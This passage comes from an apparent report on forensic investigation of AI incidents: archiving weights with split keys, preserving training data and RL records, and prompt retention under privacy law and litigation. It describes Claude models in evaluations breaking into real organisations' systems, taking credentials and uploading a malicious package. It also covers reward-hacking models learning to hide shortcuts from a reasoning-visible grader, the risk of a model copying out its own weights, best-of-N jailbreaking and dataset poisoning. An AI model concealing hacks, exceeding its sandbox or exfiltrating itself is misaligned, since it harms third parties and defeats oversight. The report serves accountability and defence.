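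The only good way to find out whether the archive works is to run the model from it. Perhaps twice a year, someone who didn't build the archive could set up the model on a clean machine, using only the stored files. They would check the hashes, run the test prompts through forced replay and compare the new probabilities with the saved ones. This would reveal problems such as a missing library or an expired licence while the engineers who remembered the system were still around to fix them. The cost table includes four such tests a year, and the total is still about a thousandth of the cost of keeping the model permanently loaded.

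### The risk of theft

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that there is a considerable case for keeping old weights but objects to a promise without exceptions. He imagines that a Claude model has been in service for some time when it turns out to be extremely good at something like building biological weapons or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. He argues that keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could copy them out. He thinks this situation is plausible and concludes that Anthropic should not have made that promise.

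*Model weight preservation* finds this objection fairly compelling. One reply is that an unconditional promise would help people cooperate with future AI systems, but the paper doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. A commitment with exceptions for safety would be more credible.

Häggström's objection is a good reason for such an exception, but the developer shouldn't be able to invoke the exception on its own. The model in his example is also the one investigators would most need to examine, to learn how a dangerous ability went undetected in testing before release. If the developer alone could decide that the weights were too dangerous to keep, it could destroy the best evidence against it and call this a safety measure. Requiring a regulator to agree before deletion would reduce that risk.

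The extra danger also depends on how the provider stores the weights. While a model is in service, copies of its weights are on many networked servers. One encrypted copy on a disconnected disk is much harder to steal, though the provider may have to guard it for decades. A commenter on Häggström's essay proposed moving a dangerous model to an offline, high-security facility, where researchers could study it for a limited time before permanently deleting it. The deletion date would have to allow for incidents that come to light only after several years.

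Encryption reduces the problem of guarding a terabyte of weights to guarding a key of perhaps 32 bytes, and the provider can split the key among several people. In secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, a chosen number of shares is enough to recover the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. For a scheme that needs two shares out of three, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

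f(x) = key + a × x

The software picks a number a at random, defines the line f(x) = key + ax, and gives the three holders f(1), f(2) and f(3). If the key is 7 and a is 5, the shares are 12, 17 and 22. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read the key at x = 0, but one holder can't work out the key alone because a line through a single point could give any key. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime and use curves of higher degree when more than two holders must agree.

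If opening the archive requires three of five shares, the provider might hold two, a regulator one and two independent institutions one each. Neither the provider nor the regulator could then open the archive secretly. If the provider went bankrupt, the three outside holders could still recover the weights, as long as one of them also had a copy of the encrypted file. This would close part of the gap Mowshowitz points out. A provider may still object that its weights are a trade secret and that this arrangement lets three outsiders open them without its consent. Requiring four shares would give the provider a veto, but the outsiders could then no longer recover the weights on their own if it went bankrupt.

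Splitting the decryption key among several holders protects only the stored copy of the weights. To replay an incident, the holders have to combine their shares, which leaves the decrypted weights in the memory of a running machine. That machine should have no network connection, and someone should inspect the results before they leave the building. Routine test runs would expose a dangerous model in the same way, so engineers should instead start the software with random weights of the same shape and check the encrypted file against its hash. The keyholders would still have to show periodically that they haven't lost their shares.

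## Keeping training data and training records

Archived versions of the adviser's model can show which update introduced its preference for the fraudulent product, but not why the update had that effect. To find out why, an investigator needs the training data, the rewards and the model versions produced between the archived ones, which usually only the developer has.

### Whether training rewarded the behaviour

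Most current models go through reinforcement learning (RL) late in training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the adviser's provider rewarded answers that simulated clients liked. If those clients liked hearing about high returns, training would have encouraged the adviser to recommend risky products, even though nobody asked for that.

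The reward settings alone would not explain why a trait changed during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this using a small artificial model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. The experimenters kept the reward the same but varied how common another trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait's level changed differently in each case.

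The paper tracks these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a single prompt, let s be an output's trait score, and let w be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average of s = Cov(w, s)

with the covariance measured over the model's outputs before the step. Training tends to raise w for outputs that score well, so an investigator can estimate the direction of the pressure from saved attempts and their rewards. If 20% of the attempts recommend the product and earn an average reward of 0.7, against 0.6 for the rest, the covariance between reward and recommendation is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. A positive value suggests that training was making the recommendation more common. It doesn't prove it, because adjusting the weights for one prompt also changes the answers to others.

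Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For calculations like these, the developer has to keep each attempt with its score, because an average reward for the whole run would hide the difference between 0.7 and 0.6.

### When the behaviour appeared

A developer with intermediate checkpoints can test them to find when the behaviour appeared. If the behaviour persisted once it appeared, the developer can test the middle checkpoint first and keep halving the interval, so about nine tests are enough for 500 checkpoints. If the behaviour occurs in only 1 in 1,000 runs, each test needs about 3,000 runs to detect it.

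A probe might be quicker, and an investigator could probably build one on an early checkpoint and use it on later ones. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared a model before RL with two versions after it, one of which had a way to cheat on programming problems during training. The directions in the activations that represented three concepts, including taking shortcuts, hardly changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical). The result covers only those three concepts.

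Even a few checkpoints can narrow the search to one stage of training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and compared them with the released models, which had also been through RL. The two groups performed very similarly on tests of cheating, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and fine-tuning, contrary to what it had expected, but warned that this may not hold for other models. If a version of the adviser trained without RL showed the same steering, investigators could concentrate on the fine-tuning data.

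### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

In October 2026 Google published an example of what researchers can learn from an old training run. A penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. The grader could see the reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty if it stopped mentioning the shortcuts.

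The account comes from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

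If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). Mentioned hacks fell by about 10%, much less than the 61% fall in hacking-related words. The model may have kept mentioning its shortcuts but used fewer words for them, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find out.

For each of two runs, the comparison needed the model's reasoning and solutions from different points in training, and a record of what the grader could see. From the final weights alone, Google could have found that the model often cheats without saying so, but not that it had once been more open. Google could have generated new attempts from an early checkpoint, but these would not have been the ones that training rewarded or penalised. The comparison covers only one pair of runs, and other differences between them may have contributed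 to the result.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research also describes an earlier, separate error that affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training. Anthropic could presumably calculate the 8% figure because it still had records of what the reward function received in each episode.

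### What to keep, and how large it is

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise developers to hash and sign their datasets and weights, take snapshots of checkpoints and record how each model descends from earlier ones. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its Olmo models, so they are a good basis for estimating how much storage this takes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model with a pre-training mix of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 9 trillion.

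The table estimates what a full set of records for such a model would require. It assumes four bytes per token, 10 million RL attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and 10,000 RL environments (the simulated tasks, with their files and software) of 2 GB each. The number of checkpoints is also an assumption. Costs are for the cheapest AWS archive storage.

| Record | What investigators can do with it | Size | Cost per month |
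|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text, exactly as tokenised | Search it, attribute behaviour to it, retrain | 24 TB | $23 |
| The larger pool of processed documents | See what the filters and sampling left out | 36 TB | $36 |
| Order of the training sequences | Find what the model saw between two checkpoints | 6 GB | Under 1 cent |
| Fine-tuning and preference data | Look for poisoned examples | Tens of GB | A few cents |
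| RL attempts with their scores | Check what training rewarded | 800 GB | 80 cents |
| RL environments | Run the tasks again | 20 TB | $20 |
| Reward settings, grader, code and logs | Interpret the scores, retrain | Mostly small, except for a grader model | Under $1 |
| 500 checkpoints, weights only | Find when the behaviour appeared | 32 TB | $32 |
| 10 resumable checkpoints | Restart training partway through | 3.8 TB | $4 |

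The total is about 117 TB, which would cost roughly $1,400 a year to store. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the model at $2.75 million. For a trillion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 500 sets of 16-bit weights plus the training tokens would take up about 1.1 PB and cost about $13,000 a year to store, still very little compared with the cost of training.

The developer should keep documents in their processed form because the model learned from that form. For example, Olmo 3's data includes academic PDFs that software converted to plain text, and a newer version of that software might convert the same PDF differently. The developer can record the order of the data by saving just the random seed and the shuffling code, though an explicit list is safer and takes only eight bytes per sequence.

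A resumable checkpoint is much larger than the released weights because it includes the state of the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the latest gradient (the direction and strength of the adjustment that the data calls for), then at each step

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

weight ← weight − η × m / (√v + ε)

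where η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ control how quickly the averages forget old gradients, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The full version also corrects both averages early in training.) At 32-bit precision, the weight, m and v take 12 bytes together. A released model typically uses one or two bytes per weight, so the resumable checkpoint is six to twelve times larger. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that means 384 GB instead of 64 GB at 16-bit precision.

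Training can restart without the optimizer's moment estimates, m and v, but it will follow a different path. A sensible compromise is to save the weights often and to save a resumable checkpoint at the start and end of each stage, together with the position in the training data, the random-number state and the learning-rate schedule.

### Searching the training text with OLMoTrace

Text search takes the least computation of the ways to look for a behaviour's source, and it requires the whole training corpus but no weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all of an Olmo model's training data for exact matches with an answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that data comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 458 tokens. The tool runs on a machine without GPUs and keeps its index on 40 TB of fast disks.

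The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other, so the software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace looks up the longest match starting at each point in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. It keeps the matches made up of the least common tokens, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks the documents by relevance.

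In one example, an Olmo model correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found a step of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. If the adviser's sales pitch turned up in 30 fine-tuning examples and nowhere else, investigators would have a very good lead, but not proof. Liu and colleagues say users should not interpret the matching documents as having caused the answer.

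Rewording also defeats exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share. An attacker could avoid detection in the same way by paraphrasing the sales pitch in every poisoned example.

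### Attribution and retraining

Gradient-based attribution can find influential examples that share no wording with the output. It requires the data, one or more checkpoints and enough computing power to calculate gradients. One simple version, TracIn, estimates the influence of a training example z on an output z′ as

Σₖ ηₖ × ∇L(wₖ, z) · ∇L(wₖ, z′)

Here wₖ is the k-th saved checkpoint, ηₖ is the learning rate at that point, and ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction error. The dot product is large if an adjustment that helps the model predict z also helps it predict z′. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but Adam rescales each step using v, so a more faithful estimate also needs the optimiser state.

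Calculating gradients for the whole corpus at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as the original training, and using ten checkpoints takes ten times as much. Liu and colleagues call influence functions, a related family of methods, intractable for trillions of tokens. But one pass over a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes only about 13 hours on an H100, or $27 at $2 an hour. So it makes sense to narrow the search by stage or by text first, then calculate gradients only for the remaining data.

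The most direct way to test an attribution estimate is ablation, which means removing the suspect examples, training again and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This requires almost everything in the table. Two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, so ablation also requires a control. Investigators might train three models with the suspect examples and three without.

The cost of repeating training depends on where the examples appear in it. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating all of Olmo 3's pre-training, including the mid-training and long-context stages, would cost about $2 million per run, or $12 million for six runs, based on the GPU counts that Ettinger and colleagues report. If the examples appeared only in the last tenth of pre-training and the developer had a resumable checkpoint from just before it, a run would cost around $200,000. Repeating post-training would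 cost at most $440,000, since the original took about nine days on 1,024 GPUs and included repeated runs with different settings. A single fine-tuning run, where the provider in the adviser case suspects poisoning, would cost much less.

### What the most open releases still lack

Complete records let outsiders check explanations that they would otherwise have to take on the developer's word. For example, Ettinger and colleagues point out that if the earlier training data already contains the test questions, a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a real one. Researchers can't rule this out for a model whose data is secret. Ai2 removed overlaps between Olmo 3's experimental RL data and the data from earlier training stages, and anyone can check the result.

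Other developers now publish similar records. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model released with checkpoints from six stages, from pre-training to RL. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) provides a separate repository for each post-training stage and reproducible versions of its datasets. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the same record-keeping methods would work inside a closed company.

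Even these releases have gaps, because developers use other companies' models to write, filter and grade their data. *Model Maps* (2026) found that Olmo 3 depends on closed models, although Ai2 describes it as "fully open". Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used an AI agent to trace such dependencies through public papers, model descriptions and code. About 75% of the dependencies it verified for Olmo 3 came from outside Ai2, including 90 external models. If one of those models introduced an unwanted behavior, Ai2's own records might contain nothing about its source beyond that model's name.

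Papers also leave out details that matter to an investigation. Olmo 3's paper mentions that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B served as a grader, but only the training scripts show that it graded certain RL prompts that had no checkable answer. In several cases, Adhikesaven and colleagues found dependencies that even the original developers hadn't known about. They also found that the data for reproducing Olmo 3 had changed after training, with a removal notice replacing some PDFs. An investigator who downloads the data today would search a slightly different corpus from the one that trained the model, so developers should keep a private copy of the original where the law allows.

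### Pressure to delete

Records that could explain an incident can also be evidence of copyright infringement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. The settlement also requires it to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, and the copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete models. Any model trained on those files would therefore outlast part of its training data.

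In 2022, the year before authors began to sue it, OpenAI deleted Books1 and Books2, two collections of books it had used to train GPT-3. The company first said it deleted them because they were not in use, and later argued that legal privilege covered its reasons. The authors suspect that it wanted to get rid of evidence. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal communications about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Nobody can now search those collections or retrain without them. If OpenAI had recorded what it deleted and why in a dated note at the time, the dispute would have been much easier to resolve.

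Privacy law also creates pressure to delete data, though on a smaller scale. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in some circumstances, with an exception for data needed to establish or defend legal claims. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said regulators could order a developer that had processed data unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. Losing a few documents out of billions hardly affects most investigations, but the missing documents could be the important ones. For example, an attacker who planted poisoned posts under a real name might request their removal.

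Licences create similar problems. A data supplier may require its customers to delete the data when a contract ends, and some model licences restrict how developers use a model's output. Llama 3's, for example, prohibits using the model's output to improve most other language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced some of the training data for SmolLM3, a small open model, to a filter trained on Llama 3's ratings. Whether this breaches the licence is unclear, but a developer who discovered such a link after training might be tempted to delete the data.

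Some datasets leave out content that users have to download from its original source. LAION-400M, an image dataset, is a list of links and captions. Some links stop working and others lead to something new, so two developers who use the same list in different years may train on different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, calculated that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough expired web addresses to control 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000. Text datasets can have the same weakness. Some of Nvidia's data for its Nemotron models contains placeholders, and a script has to fetch the missing examples. Developers should archive what they actually downloaded, because nobody can tell from the links alone whether an attacker had changed it.

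### Partial substitutes for the data

If the developer has to delete a document, it can usually still keep a record of where and when it obtained the document, the document's licence and hash, and the date and reason for deletion. An index of these records for OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents would take up 640 GB, at 200 bytes per document. It could show that the adviser's fine-tuning data included files from an unfamiliar supplier, but not what the files contained.

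If a document has been deleted, its hash can only confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches, as with a deleted prompt. The developer can also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte value remains. Publishing that value commits the developer to the entire corpus without revealing it. To prove later that a document was included, the developer need only disclose the document and about 32 hashes, which total roughly 1 KB.

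For text search, the developer could keep a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether a given phrase is probably in a collection. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per phrase, so covering every eight-token phrase in 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 5.5 TB. Unlike OLMoTrace, the filter can't show which document contained the phrase. But OLMoTrace's index needs the text itself, so a developer that kept such an index would still be keeping the text of the documents it meant to delete.

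A sealed copy held by a third party preserves far more. The developer could encrypt the corpus and split the key as it would for archived weights, and a court could control when the key holders open it. Investigators could then run searches or classifiers on the third party's machines and take away only the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has asked that independent researchers be able to run classifiers over training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If a settlement requires the data to be destroyed, the parties or the court would have to agree to an exception for the sealed copy.

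Investigators also need to know that the retained data is what the model was trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a "proof of training data". The developer commits to its data, data order, random seed and checkpoints, and a verifier retrains short segments to see whether each checkpoint leads to the next. Because models briefly overfit to recent examples, the verifier can also check whether a checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data it has supposedly just seen.

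The verifier needs the data for both checks, so this kind of proof can authenticate retained records but can't replace deleted ones. Random checks are also likely to miss a small omission. If the developer concealed poisoned examples in one of 500 segments and the verifier retrained ten at random, the verifier would have a 2% chance of choosing the right segment. In the adviser's case, the investigators could improve those odds by finding the checkpoint at which the steering appeared and then asking for the segment just before it.

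## How long prompts and outputs are kept, and the case for deleting them

An investigator with the adviser's weights, its training data and every build of its serving software could still be unable to explain the unauthorised transaction if nobody kept the client's conversation. Every method of replay starts from the context window, so without the conversation there is no input to give the model. Providers commonly delete business customers' prompts after a month or two, for good reasons.

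### Current retention periods

In a consumer app, people expect to find their old conversations, so the provider normally keeps them until the user deletes them. When a company sends requests through the API, the provider returns the answer straight away and keeps a copy mainly to look for misuse.

For consumer chats, the table uses OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). For business customers, it uses OpenAI's *Your data*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* for the developer API, and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* for the cloud service.

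| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, plus up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours |
| API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days in misuse logs; some features until deletion | Up to 30 days | 55 days on the developer API |
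| Flagged or reviewed content | No fixed limit; longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | 2 years; classifier scores 7 years | Reviewed consumer chats up to 3 years; suspicious prompts on the cloud service up to 90 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly let users of their consumer chatbots decide how long conversations are kept. A user harmed by a chatbot's advice can keep the conversation as evidence, but a user who planned a fraud with the chatbot can delete it. The company then erases the conversation within 30 days unless a classifier flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

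Sending feedback can also extend the retention period. Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversation for up to three years but disconnects them from the user's account, which could make one person's complaint hard to find.

The firm that runs the adviser can keep its own copy for as long as it likes, but shouldn't rely on a default setting to keep it. OpenAI's main programming interface, for example, stores responses for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Google's *Data logging and sharing* says that logs belonging to the developer are on by default for some calls in projects created since October 26, 2026. These logs expire after 55 days by default.

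### Zero data retention

Some business customers don't want the provider to keep their prompts at all. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request and then stores neither the prompt nor the answer. Customers usually have to apply for it. At OpenAI, the exceptions include:

- features that need storage, such as saved conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and fine-tuning;
- images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review;
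- encrypted keys and values from prompt caching, which can stay on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours;
- anything the model sends to another company's tool server, where that company's policy applies.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag.

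Anthropic's ZDR agreements make exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and Anthropic always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. An investigator might therefore learn that a classifier flagged an exchange but be unable to read what the client or the adviser wrote. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists specific actions that customers must take in several areas to get ZDR, so a firm that misses one may have logs it doesn't know about.

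Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It now keeps prompts and outputs for these models for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each may look unremarkable by itself.

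Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. OpenAI responded in August by previewing a monitoring system that works with ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted that system with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic then announced its own system, in which customers hold the logs. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use ZDR with Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Those customers' own logs are again the only likely source of a full conversation.

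### How late incidents come to light

Keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days can be enough when users complain quickly, but it was a little short for Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025. The first bug began on August 5, and the company published its full account on September 17. By then, a 30-day limit would have deleted nearly two weeks of affected API requests.

Incidents that nobody complains about can take much longer to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of text by attacking fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner.

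Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress called the company's account troubling, noting that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months.

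The transcripts came from Anthropic's own tests, so the 30-day limit for customers' data didn't apply. If it had, by the time Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24, it would have had no transcripts from before June 24. Google's 55-day limit would have kept records back to May 30. A 90-day limit would have preserved an April run only if it took place on or after April 25. Longer retention for flagged content wouldn't have helped, because the models ran without the classifiers that normally flag it.

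Without the old transcripts, Anthropic would still have had the weights and the exercises, and the victims might have had server logs. But it would have had little reason to examine any of these, since searching the transcripts was how it learned that anything had happened. Rerunning the exercises would also be a poor substitute, because the model could harm more organisations if it were connected to the internet and would face a different situation if it were not.

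In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had occurred in January 2026, between six and eight months earlier. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

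Anthropic also used the saved transcripts to revise its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, largely because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. It later restarted the models from different points in the transcripts, edited the evidence they saw and watched what they did, using the step-by-step replay described earlier for agents.

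Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In replays, clearer signs that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had stopped by itself during the original incident after realising that its target was real. In most replays it continued, so the original transcript had made it look safer than it was. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

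Developers should therefore keep transcripts of their own tests and internal agents for years. These transcripts contain few private conversations, so the usual objections to long retention are weak. But they can contain other sensitive material, such as the credentials that Claude took from its victims, so they need protection.

### The case for deletion

Customers' conversations are a much harder case. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, sometimes before they have told anyone else. The adviser's clients might mention a diagnosis to explain why they want to retire early. Google warns Gemini users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but someone who follows this warning may not be able to ask their question.

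Hardly any stored conversations will matter to an investigation. If one in a million does, a provider that keeps everything holds 999,999 other private conversations for each one that matters. The people who had those conversations bear most of the risk of keeping them and get almost none of the benefit.

A breach exposes whatever is in storage that day. A service with a million conversations a day has 30 million at risk under a 30-day limit and 730 million under a two-year limit. Encryption and access controls make theft less likely, but attackers can't steal conversations the provider has already deleted. Attackers don't always need sophisticated methods. In all three of Anthropic's original incidents, Claude got in by basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and in the most damaging one it reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data.

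Data protection law also supports deletion. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require. The possible need to explain an accident is a plausible purpose for keeping records of financial transactions, but it is probably too vague to justify keeping every chat with a general assistant for years. Where a law requires logs for a particular use, the provider or deployer has a firmer basis for keeping them.

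Businesses also hold other people's confidential information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If another company starts storing such data, these businesses may have to notify all their own customers and change their contracts.

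The strongest argument for deletion is that other privacy promises depend on what somebody does later. A company can change its policy, go bankrupt, be careless or receive a court order. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

### The preservation order in The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and asked that the deletions stop. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected to a demand to keep everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

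The plaintiffs asked again, with evidence that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang noted that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would take any steps to preserve such data without an order.

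OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, and said it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI said it was storing the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

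Some users were angry to learn that OpenAI was keeping chats they had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege* quotes Simon Willison, who thought paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies hadn't been undermined by a court order. Altman wanted the law to protect conversations with an AI in a similar way to those with a lawyer or doctor.

Wang declined to reconsider the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This is a common worry when users control the evidence, but the order also covered chats that people had deleted for ordinary personal reasons.

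OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted data ended by agreement as of September 26, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the plaintiffs had listed, most of them apparently news sites.

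The parties also disputed which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

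OpenAI's privacy objection to producing the whole sample was serious, but keeping only the relevant conversations would have made it impossible to measure how often the model reproduced articles. Forensic investigators likewise can't work out how often the adviser recommended the fraudulent product if the provider gives them only the conversations in which it did.

The case supports arguments both for and against deletion. Customers with ZDR were exempt from the order because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve, which is good evidence that deletion protects people in a way that a policy can't. But when Wang asked OpenAI for a narrow way to preserve evidence, it had none ready, and four months later it received a very broad order. A provider that had already worked out how to separate and protect a limited set of records could argue more effectively for a limited order.

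### What an investigator loses under each compromise

If one of the adviser's clients discovers the fraud four months after the conversation, a 30-day limit means the provider no longer has any record of it. Several compromises would preserve some information, but each fails in a different way.

The most common compromise is to keep flagged conversations for longer, and two years would easily cover the client's complaint. But a classifier built to catch other kinds of misuse would probably not flag the adviser's sales pitch, and saved probe scores have the same limit.

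The flagging can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic for roughly 50,000 contractors to whom Anthropic had given access. Finding suspicious exchanges afterwards required the raw transcripts, which would have been deleted under a rule of keeping only flagged content.

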